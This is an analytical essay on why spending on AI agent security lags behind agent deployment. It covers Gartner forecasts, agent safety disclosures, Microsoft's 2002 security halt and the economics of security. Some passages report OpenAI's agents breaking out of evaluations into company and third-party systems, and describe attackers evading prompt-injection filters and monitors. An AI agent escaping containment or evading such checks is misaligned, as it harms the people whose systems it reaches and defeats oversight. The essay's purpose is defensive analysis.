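### What Gartner counts

More than half of the $2.59 trillion goes on infrastructure such as servers, chips, networks and rented computing power. Another $586 billion pays for services, such as helping companies install AI, $453 billion for AI software, and only $33 billion for the models. Infrastructure spending, and so the total, rises when hardware gets more expensive. In November, Gartner attributed part of the growth in server spending to "memflation", the rising price of memory. Such price increases lower security's share of the total without making any agent less secure.

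The $2.8 billion covers software and platforms that organisations buy. Gartner divides it into these segments:

| Segment | Broad purpose | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Protecting software built on models | $508 million | $851 million |
| AI usage control | Limiting which AI services staff use, and with what data | $433 million | $749 million |
| AI governance platforms | Tracking a company's AI systems and applying its policies | $275 million | $462 million |
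| AI gateways | Checking traffic between applications and models | $251 million | $429 million |
| Other | Not broken down | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |
| Total | | $2,835 million | $4,783 million |

Much of this spending has little to do with agents. Usage control, for example, largely concerns employees pasting company data into chatbots. "Other" makes up 48% of the total, so the public figures don't show how much goes towards protecting agents.

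The figures also measure spending rather than how well the products work. The full price of a prompt injection filter counts toward the total, even though adaptive attacks usually got past the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

### Using AI for defence

Gartner's table of AI spending includes a larger category, AI cybersecurity, worth $51.3 billion in 2026. It combines securing AI with what Gartner calls AI-amplified security, or security products with AI built in. Software Strategies Blog's *Roundup of agentic AI forecasts and market estimates, 2026* (2026), which draws on Gartner's reports to paying clients, puts AI-amplified security at $48.5 billion. That is 17 times the spending on securing AI, a gap the blog calls a structural imbalance.

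The comparison is less damning than it sounds because AI-amplified security comes out of existing security budgets, as *Gartner's AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth* explains. When a firewall maker adds AI detection to its product, what customers pay to renew presumably starts to count as AI-amplified security, even if they made no decision about AI. Gartner also expects the ratio to fall to about 12 by 2030, when it forecasts $204.5 billion for AI-amplified security and $16.4 billion for securing AI.

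### Six possible comparisons

Gartner has raised its estimate of total AI spending since May. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), reproduces the November table, which puts the total at $2.75 trillion for 2026 and $4.05 trillion for 2027. Against that total and five smaller markets, spending on securing AI looks like this:

| Compared with | 2026 | Securing AI as a percentage | 2027 | Securing AI as a percentage |
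|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI spending | $2,746 billion | 0.10% | $4,050 billion | 0.12% |
| AI software | $458 billion | 0.6% | $649 billion | 0.7% |
| All information security | $247.5 billion | 1.1% | $276.1 billion | 1.7% |
| Agentic software | $208 billion | 1.4% | $381 billion | 1.3% |
| AI models and platforms | $64 billion | 4.4% | $98 billion | 4.9% |
| AI agents and assistants | $30 billion | 9% | $67 billion | 7% |

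The information security totals come from Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner's 12.7% forecast* and a companion post. Gartner (2026) published the $64 billion figure for models and platforms in July, and the matching lines of the November table add up to $98 billion for 2027. Spending on securing AI is part of both AI spending and information security spending, while the other rows compare it with separate markets.

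All AI spending is the least useful comparison. A rule that restricts an agent's payments takes about the same work to write whether the agent runs on ten servers or ten thousand, so there is no reason for security spending to grow in step with hardware. Models and platforms are closer to what an attacker would target. Agentic software is the closest match to agents, but it includes agent features that vendors have added to ordinary business programs. Gartner lists the last row, agents and assistants, separately from AI software.

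Other analysts define these markets differently. Software Strategies Blog cites the consultancy Deloitte's estimate of $8.5 billion for the whole agent market in 2026, about 4% of Gartner's figure for agentic software. Measured against Deloitte's estimate, spending on securing AI would equal a third of spending on agents. The blog also reports that Gartner's forecast of cybersecurity spending in 2027 differs from that of its competitor IDC by $86 billion, 18 times the size of the entire securing-AI market that year.

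The ratios range from 0.1% to 33%, so a single year's ratio is poor evidence on its own. A change in the ratio over time, using the same denominator, is more informative.

### Security is growing faster than AI, but slower than agents

Gartner expects spending on securing AI to grow 83% in 2026, against 47% for all AI spending in the May forecast. This is the best argument that the gap is already closing. At those rates, security's share of AI spending would rise by a factor of 1.83 ÷ 1.47, or about a quarter, each year. Starting from 0.109%, it would reach 1% after *n* years, where

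0.109% × (1.83 ÷ 1.47)ⁿ = 1%

which gives an *n* of about ten. With the growth rates that Gartner forecasts for 2027, 68.7% and 47.5%, it would take about 17 years from the November figures.

Neither calculation is a prediction. Ten years of 47% growth would bring annual AI spending to about $122 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy. Gartner's more cautious long-range forecast from December 2025, as reported by Software Strategies Blog, is that $11.6 billion of the $4.71 trillion spent on AI in 2029 will go to securing it, or about $2.50 per $1,000.

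Even that may be too high, because Gartner keeps raising its forecast for total AI spending. In January, it expected $2.53 trillion for 2026 (Gartner, 2026), and by September it expected $2.7 trillion (Kitson, 2026). It also raised its 2027 infrastructure forecast by $649 billion between January and November. But its forecasts for spending on securing AI stayed at $2.8 billion and $4.8 billion in the December, July and October editions.

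Gartner's figures for AI cybersecurity spending are identical in its January and May tables, to the nearest million dollars, for all three years. Gartner probably had not re-estimated them, so security's share of AI spending may have fallen between editions only because Gartner updated the total. The fall therefore doesn't show that buyers ignored security while they ordered more servers.

Spending on securing AI is growing faster than spending on chips and buildings but, more worryingly, slower than spending on agents, the systems that most need protection. *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that Gartner expects spending on AI agents and assistants to rise 123% in 2027, compared with 69% for securing AI. Spending on agentic software also grows faster, by 136% in 2026 and 83% in 2027. Businesses will spend $73 on agentic software for every dollar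 they spend on securing AI in 2026, and $80 in 2027. Gartner's figure for agentic software in 2027 has barely changed across three editions of its forecast, so revisions to that figure don't explain the widening gap.

Investors have put money into agent security faster than customers have. Software Strategies Blog counts $790 million raised in the 11 weeks to October 14, 2026 by six startups that sell security for agents, equal to 28% of the year's securing-AI market. More than half of the $790 million went to Cyera, which began in data security and has since added a product for monitoring agents, so some of the money will probably pay for work other than agent security. The funding also won't protect anyone until customers buy the products it pays for.

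Some of the reported acceleration comes from a change in what Gartner counts. In June 2026 it added securing AI to its information security forecast, in a catch-all category called "other security software". Before the change, Gartner expected the category's annual growth to slow to 3.6% by 2030. Afterward, it expected growth to reach 20.1%. Software Strategies Blog calls the whole category the "securing AI segment" and says it will become the largest item in business security by 2029, but securing AI accounts for only $16.4 billion of the $37.6 billion forecast for the category in 2030.

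### Spending that Gartner does not count

Gartner's figure is a forecast of what customers buy, so it leaves out what AI developers spend on their own security. That spending includes OpenAI's work on its automated attacker GPT-Red, the tests Anthropic commissions from outside companies, and the engineers' time that went into the sandboxes built into Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI's pause in training after the July break-in was also a security cost.

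These budgets would have to be very large to change the comparison with all AI spending. For security to reach 1% of the 2026 total, developers and others would need to be spending about $25 billion that Gartner does not count, nearly as much as the $28 billion it expects customers to spend on generative AI models this year. Missing data could more easily change the comparisons in which security looks best funded. Against spending on models and platforms, for example, an extra $2.8 billion would double security's 4.4%.

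Companies would also have trouble separating security spending from other spending. Training a model to ignore injections uses the same computers and often the same staff as training it to follow instructions well. CaMeL also almost triples an agent's token use, so nearly two-thirds of the model bill would go to security. Gartner would presumably record all of it as spending on models and infrastructure, which would make security's share look smaller.

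Other costs fall under older budgets. A company that gives each agent its own account with limited permissions would normally pay for this through identity and access management, the systems that control who can log in and what they can reach. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects spending on these systems to grow 8.6% in 2027, compared with 11.6% for information security as a whole. If companies were rapidly extending least privilege to their agents, some of that spending should appear in this category.

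Secure by design also makes spending figures harder to interpret, because it shifts security work from customers to makers. If a maker prevents an agent from sending data to unknown addresses, its customers do not need to buy a product that watches for such leaks. If every maker did this, sales of AI security products might fall while agents became safer. A low sales forecast could therefore mean either that makers have done the work or that nobody has.

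### What agents' makers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields of information about each, such as its tools, its price and how a user can stop it. The researchers used public documents and demonstrations and ran no tests. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The Index describes the agents as they were on December 31, 2025.

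Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including guardrails, sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents, or 56%. By subtraction, about 8% of entries in the other fields had no public information. Safety information was missing most often for agents that automate business tasks (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%).

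| Safety information | Number of the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting flaws | 18 |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Built-in defences against prompt injection, among consumer agents | 7 |

AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that 13 of the agents showed frontier levels of autonomy, meaning they could work for long stretches with little human involvement. The makers of only four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the rest, the makers at most described tests of the underlying model. Staufer, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, objects that critical behaviour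 also comes from an agent's planning, tools and memory. Claude Opus 4.6's very different results in coding and on a desktop support this.

Developers also publish few capability test scores. They reported capability benchmark results for nine of the 30 agents and some internal safety results for five. That gap is modest, and much smaller than the one between safety information and ordinary product information, which companies need to publish to sell their products.

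A company may also do security work without publishing the details. HubSpot, which makes business software, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results, so its customers have some protection that the Index cannot measure. Perplexity published research on reducing prompt injection but no evaluation of how well its Comet browser resists it, and in 2025 security researchers found several ways to inject commands into the browser. Disclosure does not guarantee safety either. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but it is also among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns.

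The Index is therefore strong evidence that buyers lack the information to judge most agents, but weaker evidence that makers neglect security. It is also nearly a year old. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published far more detailed results on prompt injection than most makers had by the end of 2025, though both companies were already among the most open.

Surveys of the companies that use agents come closer to measuring practice. Software Strategies Blog reports Gartner's finding that 34% of organisations manage their agents' identities with tools designed for people, and that another 15% have no approach. In a separate Gartner report, half of organisations had no defined way of limiting what agents can access. The companies reported these gaps themselves, so the figures reflect security work they know they have not done rather than a lack of disclosure.

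### Thirty months from problem to design

Time is another way to measure the lag. Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, and Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL 30 months later, in March 2025. Makers did not wait for a solution, and 24 of the 30 agents in the Index came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

The length of the delay depends on which defense is taken as its end. Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern behind CaMeL seven months after he named prompt injection, while ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode arrived after 45 months. CaMeL's results on AgentDyn showed that it is only a partial solution.

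A 30-month delay is short by the standards of computer security: SQL injection attacks took more than a decade to peak. But this comparison makes AI security look somewhat better than it is, because agents have spread faster than the web did. A delay matters more when most of the leading products appear during it.

Research on agents has grown just as quickly. Staufer and colleagues found that more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Their count includes security papers but doesn't separate them, so it doesn't show security's share of the research. Estimating that share would require judgment calls, such as whether a paper on making models follow the right instructions is about security or capability.

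### Protections that companies already have

Nobody has established what share of AI spending should go to security, and the 1% used above is only a round number. The right amount depends on how much harm another dollar would prevent, which may be very little for an agent that can only draft text but a great deal for one that can pay invoices. Gartner's categories don't separate these two kinds of agent.

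Some companies leave cheap and well-understood protections unused. OpenAI was not running its existing monitors on the evaluations from which its agents escaped, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and half of the organisations in Gartner's survey had not applied least privilege to their agents in any defined way. These gaps are better evidence of a lag than any of the spending ratios, because identifying them doesn't require knowing the right budget. Spending is also a limited measure of the lag, since turning on a sandbox or removing a permission costs so little that Gartner's forecast would hardly change if every company did it.

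## Why security is funded late: Microsoft in 2002 and AI agents now

Like AI companies now, Microsoft once left cheap protections unused. In 2001 its products installed many features that most customers did not need, a practice criticized in Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002). That July, Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), attacked Microsoft's web server software, even on Windows machines that nobody was using as web servers. It infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Six months later, Microsoft stopped work on Windows to change how it built software.

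### The memo and the halt

Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed the company's 50,000 employees on January 15, 2002, to make "Trustworthy Computing" the highest priority. In the memo, which Microsoft has published in full, he told staff that when a new feature competed with a security fix, "we need to choose security". His reasons were largely commercial. Customers would not use Microsoft's new internet services unless they trusted them, and a flaw in one product now damaged the whole company's reputation. Michael Howard, a Microsoft engineer, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he gave Gates his book *Writing Secure Code* after a two-hour meeting in December 2001, and that Gates had read it by the following Monday.

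Microsoft planned to stop developing new operating system software for all of February 2002, according to Redmondmag's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002). The halt lasted nearly twice as long. It interrupted the work of more than 8,500 engineers and cost over $100 million, according to *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002). By January 2003, a Microsoft vice president was citing ten weeks, $200 million and about 11,000 trained engineers, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003*. The later figures may cover more work. In either case, Microsoft paid mainly for its engineers' time and gave up about two months of new features.

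Worms continued to hit Microsoft's products after the halt. In January 2003, Slammer attacked SQL Server, Microsoft's database. *Slammer Worm* (Cherry, 2003) compared its effect on the database team with Code Red's on the Windows team, and described customers' worry that each product group might need its own crisis before it took security seriously. In August, Blaster infected at least 100,000 Windows systems (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005, *The Blaster Worm*). Microsoft's engineers had reviewed Windows Server 2003 during the halt, but Blaster exploited the product's first "critical" flaw (Berniker, 2003, *Worm Blasts Windows Users Worldwide*).

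### The Security Development Lifecycle

An eWeek timeline dates the formal version of the new process, the Security Development Lifecycle, to January 2004. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what it required of a product team at each stage.

While the team is planning a product, a central security group assigns it an adviser. During design, the team identifies the components that security depends on and measures the "attack surface", meaning everything an outsider can reach. It also does threat modelling, in which engineers list what the software must protect, every way of reaching it, and a countermeasure for each serious threat. While writing code, they run tools that scan for known kinds of mistake and feed the program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Once the software works, the whole team sets aside time to review code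 for security, including old, unchanged code. Two to six months before release, the central group does its own review. After release, the team studies each reported flaw to find out why the earlier stages missed it.

Microsoft made the process mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to the internet. Its security staff considered threat modelling the most valuable part. They did not consider penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, a way to achieve security. If it found many flaws, they took that as a sign that the earlier stages had failed. Threat modelling might also have helped Copilot's designers. A complete list of the ways data could leave Copilot would have included the images in a displayed answer, which EchoLeak used.

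### Did it work?

Two years after the halt, Microsoft published these counts of security bulletins, the notices it issues when it fixes flaws:

| Product | Before | After | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 (serious flaws only) | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on sale |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after a reviewed update | 13 | 3 | 15 months |
| Exchange 2000, before and after a reviewed update | 7 | 1 | 21 months |

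These are the best before-and-after figures available, but they have many problems. Microsoft compiled them and chose the periods. A year later, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gave the Windows comparison as 62 against 24, a much smaller improvement. Lipner and Howard say their chart of the same comparison covers the first year after release. If so, Microsoft issued 15 serious bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in 45 days, after issuing only nine in the first 320 days. More likely, the two counts follow different rules or cover different periods.

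Microsoft also had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated that system's bulletins years later. In October 2003, midway through the 320-day period for Windows Server 2003, it began releasing patches monthly, which may have led it to combine fixes it would previously have announced separately.

A bulletin also records a flaw that somebody found and Microsoft fixed, so a low count can mean that few flaws existed or that few people looked. Communications of the ACM's *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security* compares this to setting a mousetrap, where a catch proves that the house had a mouse but an empty trap may only mean that the bait was wrong.

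The improvement was probably still real, though nobody can say how large it was. The counts fell for three different products. Windows Vista, a later version, needed 9 rounds of patching in its first year, compared with 26 for Windows XP. The monthly schedule exaggerates that difference too. But outside analysts interviewed by Computerworld accepted that Vista had fewer vulnerabilities, even though they questioned whether such counts were a good measure.

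In 2024, a US government review board investigated a break-in at Microsoft and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos" of 2002, GeekWire reports. The board suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider putting security ahead of new features, much as Gates had.

### Anderson's explanation

A month before Gates's memo, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who described the reference monitor) presented a paper on why companies sell insecure software. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He later recalled in *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) that many people date the economic study of security from that paper.

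Software markets reward whoever gets big first. Each new user makes a system like Windows more attractive to developers, whose programs attract more users, and leaving becomes expensive for everyone. A company in such a race risks losing if it delays a product for security work. Anderson calls the resulting attitude, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", perfectly rational. Strict security also makes programs harder to write, which drives away the developers a young platform needs most. Windows NT had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with an administrator's rights. The date of Gates's memo fits this account, because by 2002 Windows had won its market and Microsoft had more to lose from distrust than from a two-month delay.

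Buyers can't fix this if they can't tell secure products from insecure ones. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who might get either will offer $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad ones come to market, and the price falls to $1,000. A software maker that spends heavily on security is like the owner of a good car, because its customers won't pay extra for security they can't see.

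Independent testing is the usual remedy, but its value depends on who pays for it. Anderson objects to schemes in which the vendor chooses and pays the tester, because they reward the tester who asks the fewest questions. The same concern applies when AI companies commission tests of their own agents, although Anthropic did publish the attacks that Apollo Research got past its classifier.

Part of the loss from a breach also falls on other people. Anderson's best evidence comes from disputed cash machine withdrawals. In America, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless until fraud became epidemic. American banks had much less fraud, and they spent less on security than the European banks but spent it more effectively. So low spending on security does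 not always mean neglect, and spending may not be low even when other people bear the losses.

### How much a company should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned the spending decision into a formula. In its simplest version, a company that spends *z* dollars on protecting some information has a breach probability of

*v* ÷ (*αz* + 1)

where *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds with no extra spending and *α* measures how much each dollar helps. If a breach costs *L*, the company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. That gives

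*z* = (√(*αvL*) − 1) ÷ *α*

Suppose an attack is certain, *v* is 0.5, a breach costs $10 million and *α* is 0.00001 per dollar, so that the first $100,000 halves the risk. Then *αvL* is 50, its square root is about 7.07, and the best budget is about $607,000. With no security spending, the company could expect to lose $5 million, so the best budget is about 12% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that this share never exceeds 37% for two broad families of formula, so a company that spends far less than it stands to lose isn't necessarily careless.

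If the company bears only a fifth of the loss and its customers bear the rest, its own *L* is $2 million, and the same calculation gives a very different budget.

| | Company bears the whole loss | Company bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending for the company | $607,000 | $216,000 |
| Probability of a breach | 7% | 16% |
| Expected loss to everyone | $707,000 | $1,581,000 |
| Spending plus expected loss | $1,314,000 | $1,797,000 |

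The second company saves $391,000 on security and adds $874,000 to the total expected loss, but it bears only $175,000 of that increase. Spending less is therefore in its own interest, even though it leaves everyone together $483,000 worse off.

Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out several things that matter for agents. It covers a single moment, so it omits the advantage of reaching the market first, which is half of Anderson's argument. It holds the threat constant, although attackers will presumably try harder as agents handle more money. It excludes catastrophic losses and disagreements between a company's managers and its security chief. It also treats each set of information separately, although a single flaw in a popular agent would expose thousands of companies at once. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate the model's probabilities.

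The model's most awkward assumption is that security spending reduces only the chance of a breach, not the resulting loss. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains from a hijack, however likely the hijack is.

In another version of the formula, protection becomes extremely expensive when information is very vulnerable. Using a potential loss of $400,000 and the same *α*, Gordon and Loeb find that spending pays only when the vulnerability *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, a company does best to spend nothing. For an agent that almost any attacker could hijack, this would mean deploying it unprotected. The model doesn't include the sensible alternatives of withdrawing the agent or taking away its access.

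### Do the same causes hold back agent security?

The race to release fits the evidence, though its effect is hard to isolate. Most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index came out or gained major features while prompt injection was still an unsolved problem. MCP seems to fit Anderson's account even better, because a standard for tools is worth little until many people write tools for it. Claude Code leaves local MCP servers outside its sandbox, which suits tool makers as administrator rights suited Windows developers. But many people also adopted OpenClaw, one programmer's project, so demand for capability can spread an insecure product even when companies aren't racing to release it.

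Lost usefulness probably explains more. A company that switches to CaMeL sees the failed tasks and the larger bill at once, but not the attacks it prevented. This makes Akerlof's problem worse, because buyers can't see most of the benefit of security. Makers respond by offering protection as an option, as with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and Copilot's controls on outside email. But lost usefulness doesn't explain every case. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default even though it makes the product more pleasant in at least one way, by sparing users most permission prompts.

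Who pays for a breach is unsettled. If a criminal had used EchoLeak, the stolen data would have belonged to Microsoft's customers and often to those customers' clients. Hugging Face had to clean up after OpenAI's agents. California's suit may show how much of such a loss a court will make a developer pay, but it is only weeks old. For now, a developer has to guess its share, and in the example above the best budget ranges from $216,000 to $607,000 depending on that guess.

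Even so, liability can't explain OpenAI's own conduct in July. The agents also got into OpenAI's systems, so the company had good reason to run its existing monitors on those evaluations, but it didn't. A company that thought a break-out very unlikely would do the same, however much of the loss it expected to bear. Making OpenAI bear more of the loss would have helped only if it had also made someone reconsider how likely a break-out was.

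Specialists are plausibly in short supply for some of the work. Lipner and Howard found that new graduates, and most engineers already in the industry, lacked the skills to write secure software. Microsoft trained its own staff rather than wait for universities to do it, typically in half a day. It also made a yearly refresher compulsory and kept the central team of experts small. Setting an agent's permissions takes skills no rarer than these. Designing adaptive attacks or investigating a swarm of agents takes rarer ones. The critics' complaint that developers rely on too few outside groups suggests that few people can do this work, but it doesn't establish how many.

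CISA, the US agency that led the international campaign for secure by design, lost about a third of its staff in 2025, or roughly 1,000 people. It still helps write guidance on agents, which takes only a handful of experts. Helping a company in Hugging Face's position, or pressing makers one by one to change their defaults, takes many more. The cuts may well prolong the lag, though they can't have caused it, since agents were already spreading before 2025.

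Most companies also pay for agent security from a budget that covers other security needs. BCG, a consultancy, surveyed about 300 heads of cybersecurity in 2026. More than 80% were still increasing their budgets into 2027, but they had to protect their existing networks, secure new AI systems, respond to attackers who use AI, and pay vendors more for AI features. Only 23% monitored or logged their agents, and fewer than 20% had adopted prompt injection detection.

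This is weak evidence. BCG advises companies on such spending, its respondents described their own work, and heads of security seldom say they have enough money. BCG also reports that companies with more of these controls were far less likely to suffer serious harm from AI-related weaknesses, but well-run companies may have both more controls and fewer accidents. The low figure for injection detection may not reflect a shortage of money, since Nasr and colleagues easily got past such filters. The figure for logging is harder to excuse, because logging is old technology and useful whatever the attack.

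The survey does suggest that it matters who decides, because the department that wants an agent gets the benefit while the security department has to find the money to protect it. If the first department had to pay for security itself, the company might deploy fewer or more limited agents. Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out this kind of conflict.

### Was the missing ingredient money or knowledge?

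A defender of the AI companies could reply that the problem is technical and that incentives aren't to blame. No company could buy a complete defence against prompt injection in 2024, and none can now, so it would have been foolish to spend more on something that doesn't work.

The Gordon-Loeb formula shows why budgets can't settle the matter. Keep *v* at 0.5 and the total loss at $10 million, and change only the company's share of the loss or what a dollar of security achieves:

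| Company | *α* per dollar | Best spending | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss | 0.00001 | $607,000 | 7% |
| Bears a fifth of the loss | 0.00001 | $216,000 | 16% |
| Bears the whole loss, but security barely works | 0.00000022 | $222,000 | 48% |
| Bears the whole loss, and security works very well | 0.0001 | $214,000 | 2% |

The last three companies spend almost the same amount, but for different reasons. One does so because others bear most of the damage, another because nobody knows how to prevent it, and the third because preventing it is cheap. Gartner's readers see only the budgets, so they could not tell these companies apart.

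Another of Anderson's examples shows how security spending can achieve very little. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds a great many, but probably not the one the attacker found. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it at 10%, although his own figures give 1%. Paying for more testing hardly helps. He says it does help to make a single fix that removes a whole class of bugs, or to make the security-critical part small enough to check completely. Parameterised queries removed a whole class of bugs in this way, but agents have no equivalent fix.

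Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to better security in 2002. Schneier on Security's list of demands, published the week after Gates's memo, included keeping data separate from code, installing only what the customer needs, running downloaded programs in a sandbox, and no longer running server software with an administrator's rights. All of these were possible with existing knowledge. Microsoft later built better tools for scanning and testing code, but it halted development first. The technology had changed little between early 2001 and early 2002, but Code Red had made insecurity expensive for Microsoft itself.

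With agents, the answer depends on the threat. For prompt injection, the companies' defender is largely right. Even CaMeL can't handle open-ended tasks, and in 2024 a customer couldn't have bought an agent that did such work with guaranteed protection against prompt injection at any price. Better incentives might have brought the research forward, since almost two years passed between Willison's idea and CaMeL, but nobody paid for earlier research, so this is a guess.

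The defence is much weaker for containing an agent that goes beyond its task. Security engineers had known for decades how to isolate untrusted programs, and OpenAI already had its monitors. But it took the July break-in to make the company tighten its isolation and monitoring, just as it had taken a worm to make Microsoft act.

Better evidence could come from a case where the law changes but the technology doesn't, as with Anderson's banks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will come close to this in December 2027, when its rules on secure defaults start to apply to installed agents but generally not to web-only assistants. If makers tighten the settings of installed agents around that date but not those of comparable web assistants, weak incentives were holding them back. Because the two kinds of product differ in other ways, how much each one's settings change matters more than the difference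 between them at any one time.

The opposite test would be a new defence that handles open-ended tasks at little extra cost. If makers switched it on for everyone within months, without a new law or another disaster, then they had lacked knowledge. If they sold it as an optional extra, then lack of knowledge was not the obstacle. In either case, researchers should record default settings and actual losses as well as budgets, because a study of budgets alone would have ranked the American banks below the European ones.

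## Research and funding proposals for closing the gap

Agent security lags partly because knowledge is missing and partly because companies don't use protections they already have. Research funding can help with missing knowledge, but it will do little to make companies turn on a sandbox that they ship disabled. They need an incentive to do that, such as liability for losses or a large customer's purchasing terms.

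### Current programmes

Governments were paying for related research before agents became common. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and two philanthropic partners set up Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million university research programme. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend and on controlling those that don't. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws by themselves.

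Companies mostly contribute access to their models. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which offers credits for finding flaws in important software and a much smaller sum in cash for open-source security groups. Anthropic and Google have also used AI to write mathematical proofs about widely used programs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre funds similar proofs about seL4, a small operating-system kernel that one research group wants to use to isolate agents from each other.

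| Programme | Who pays | Sum and date | What it buys | Cause of the lag | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and philanthropists | $20 million, 2023 | University research | Missing knowledge | $10.9 million in first awards |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59 million, 2024 | Mathematical guarantees | Missing knowledge | Theory and software tools |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million at launch, 2025 | Research on alignment and control | Missing knowledge | First grants in 2026 |
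| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | $29.5 million in prizes, 2023–25 | Automatic repair of flaws | Too few specialists | 54 planted flaws found and 43 repaired in the final |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, 2026 | Searches for flaws in important software | Too few specialists | Thousands of serious flaws, by Anthropic's count |
| seL4 on Arm processors | National Cyber Security Centre | Continuing support, 2026 | Proof that programs stay isolated | Missing knowledge | Isolation proof complete |
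| Proofs for 123 libraries | Anthropic, with Theorem | A few weeks' work, 2026 | Proofs that programs don't crash | Cost of verification | 239 entry points proved |
| AlphaProof Code | Google | Company research, 2026 | Proofs about the Signal messenger | Cost of verification | Key security properties proved |

The four government programmes with a stated sum total roughly $145 million over several years, about a twentieth of what Gartner expects customers to spend on securing AI in 2026 alone. That total overstates the funding for securing agents, because it includes the DARPA contest, which paid for using AI to defend other software. Glasswing also funds the use of AI to defend other software, and its $100 million is in credits, which probably cost Anthropic less than that to provide.

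### Tests that an attacker would recognise

A standard adaptive test for system-level defences is the most useful thing a funder could pay for now. Narisetty and colleagues have written a protocol for one. The attacker knows the policy and can tune the wording of an injection against the monitor, fake the source of a piece of data, talk the user into approving a blocked action, and look for leaks in the monitor's behaviour. Testers record the attack success rate, the tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and the extra computing it needs.

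Their own trial of Progent covered a small part of this and ran on a single graphics processor, so money is not the main obstacle. The field lacks a tester with no product to sell who will run the same test on every system and keep changing the attacks. Ma and colleagues' comparison of ten defences comes closest, but their attacker didn't know which defence it faced. NIST's agent standards initiative or the UK institute could host such a test.

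Narisetty and colleagues next want to know whether an attacker can succeed using only actions that the policy permits. For example, an agent may be allowed to pay invoices from approved suppliers, and one of those suppliers could send an inflated invoice. A rule that checks only the recipient would allow the payment. If tests showed how often such attacks work, a builder could decide which payments need a spending limit or a person's approval, and could compare CaMeL with Progent for the same job.

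### Provenance and policies

Developers want to check where each value in a tool call came from without rewriting their existing agents. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether this is possible, because a monitor placed only on the tools can't track what the model does with text between calls. If an email spells out an account number in words and the model writes it in digits, a monitor that compares text will find no match. A more cautious monitor would treat everything the model writes after reading the email as untrusted, but this blocks a lot of legitimate work.

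The labels also have to be correct when data enters the system. Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail at this step, where software has to decide who each part of a message came from. A reliable way to label incoming data would protect users who paste a stranger's text into a request.

Research is also needed on how to write an agent's permission policy, because a small company will not write good rules for thirty tools, and models make mistakes when they write them. One useful result would be a program that compares a policy with a month of the agent's real work and lists the permissions the agent never used. The company could then remove them with some confidence.

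Some tasks may be impossible to secure with any policy. For example, "Read this email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" requires the agent to act on a stranger's text. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deepest open problem in the area is the lack of a principled account of which such tasks can be secured. With such an account, a builder could turn down a task at the design stage instead of discovering the problem after an attack.

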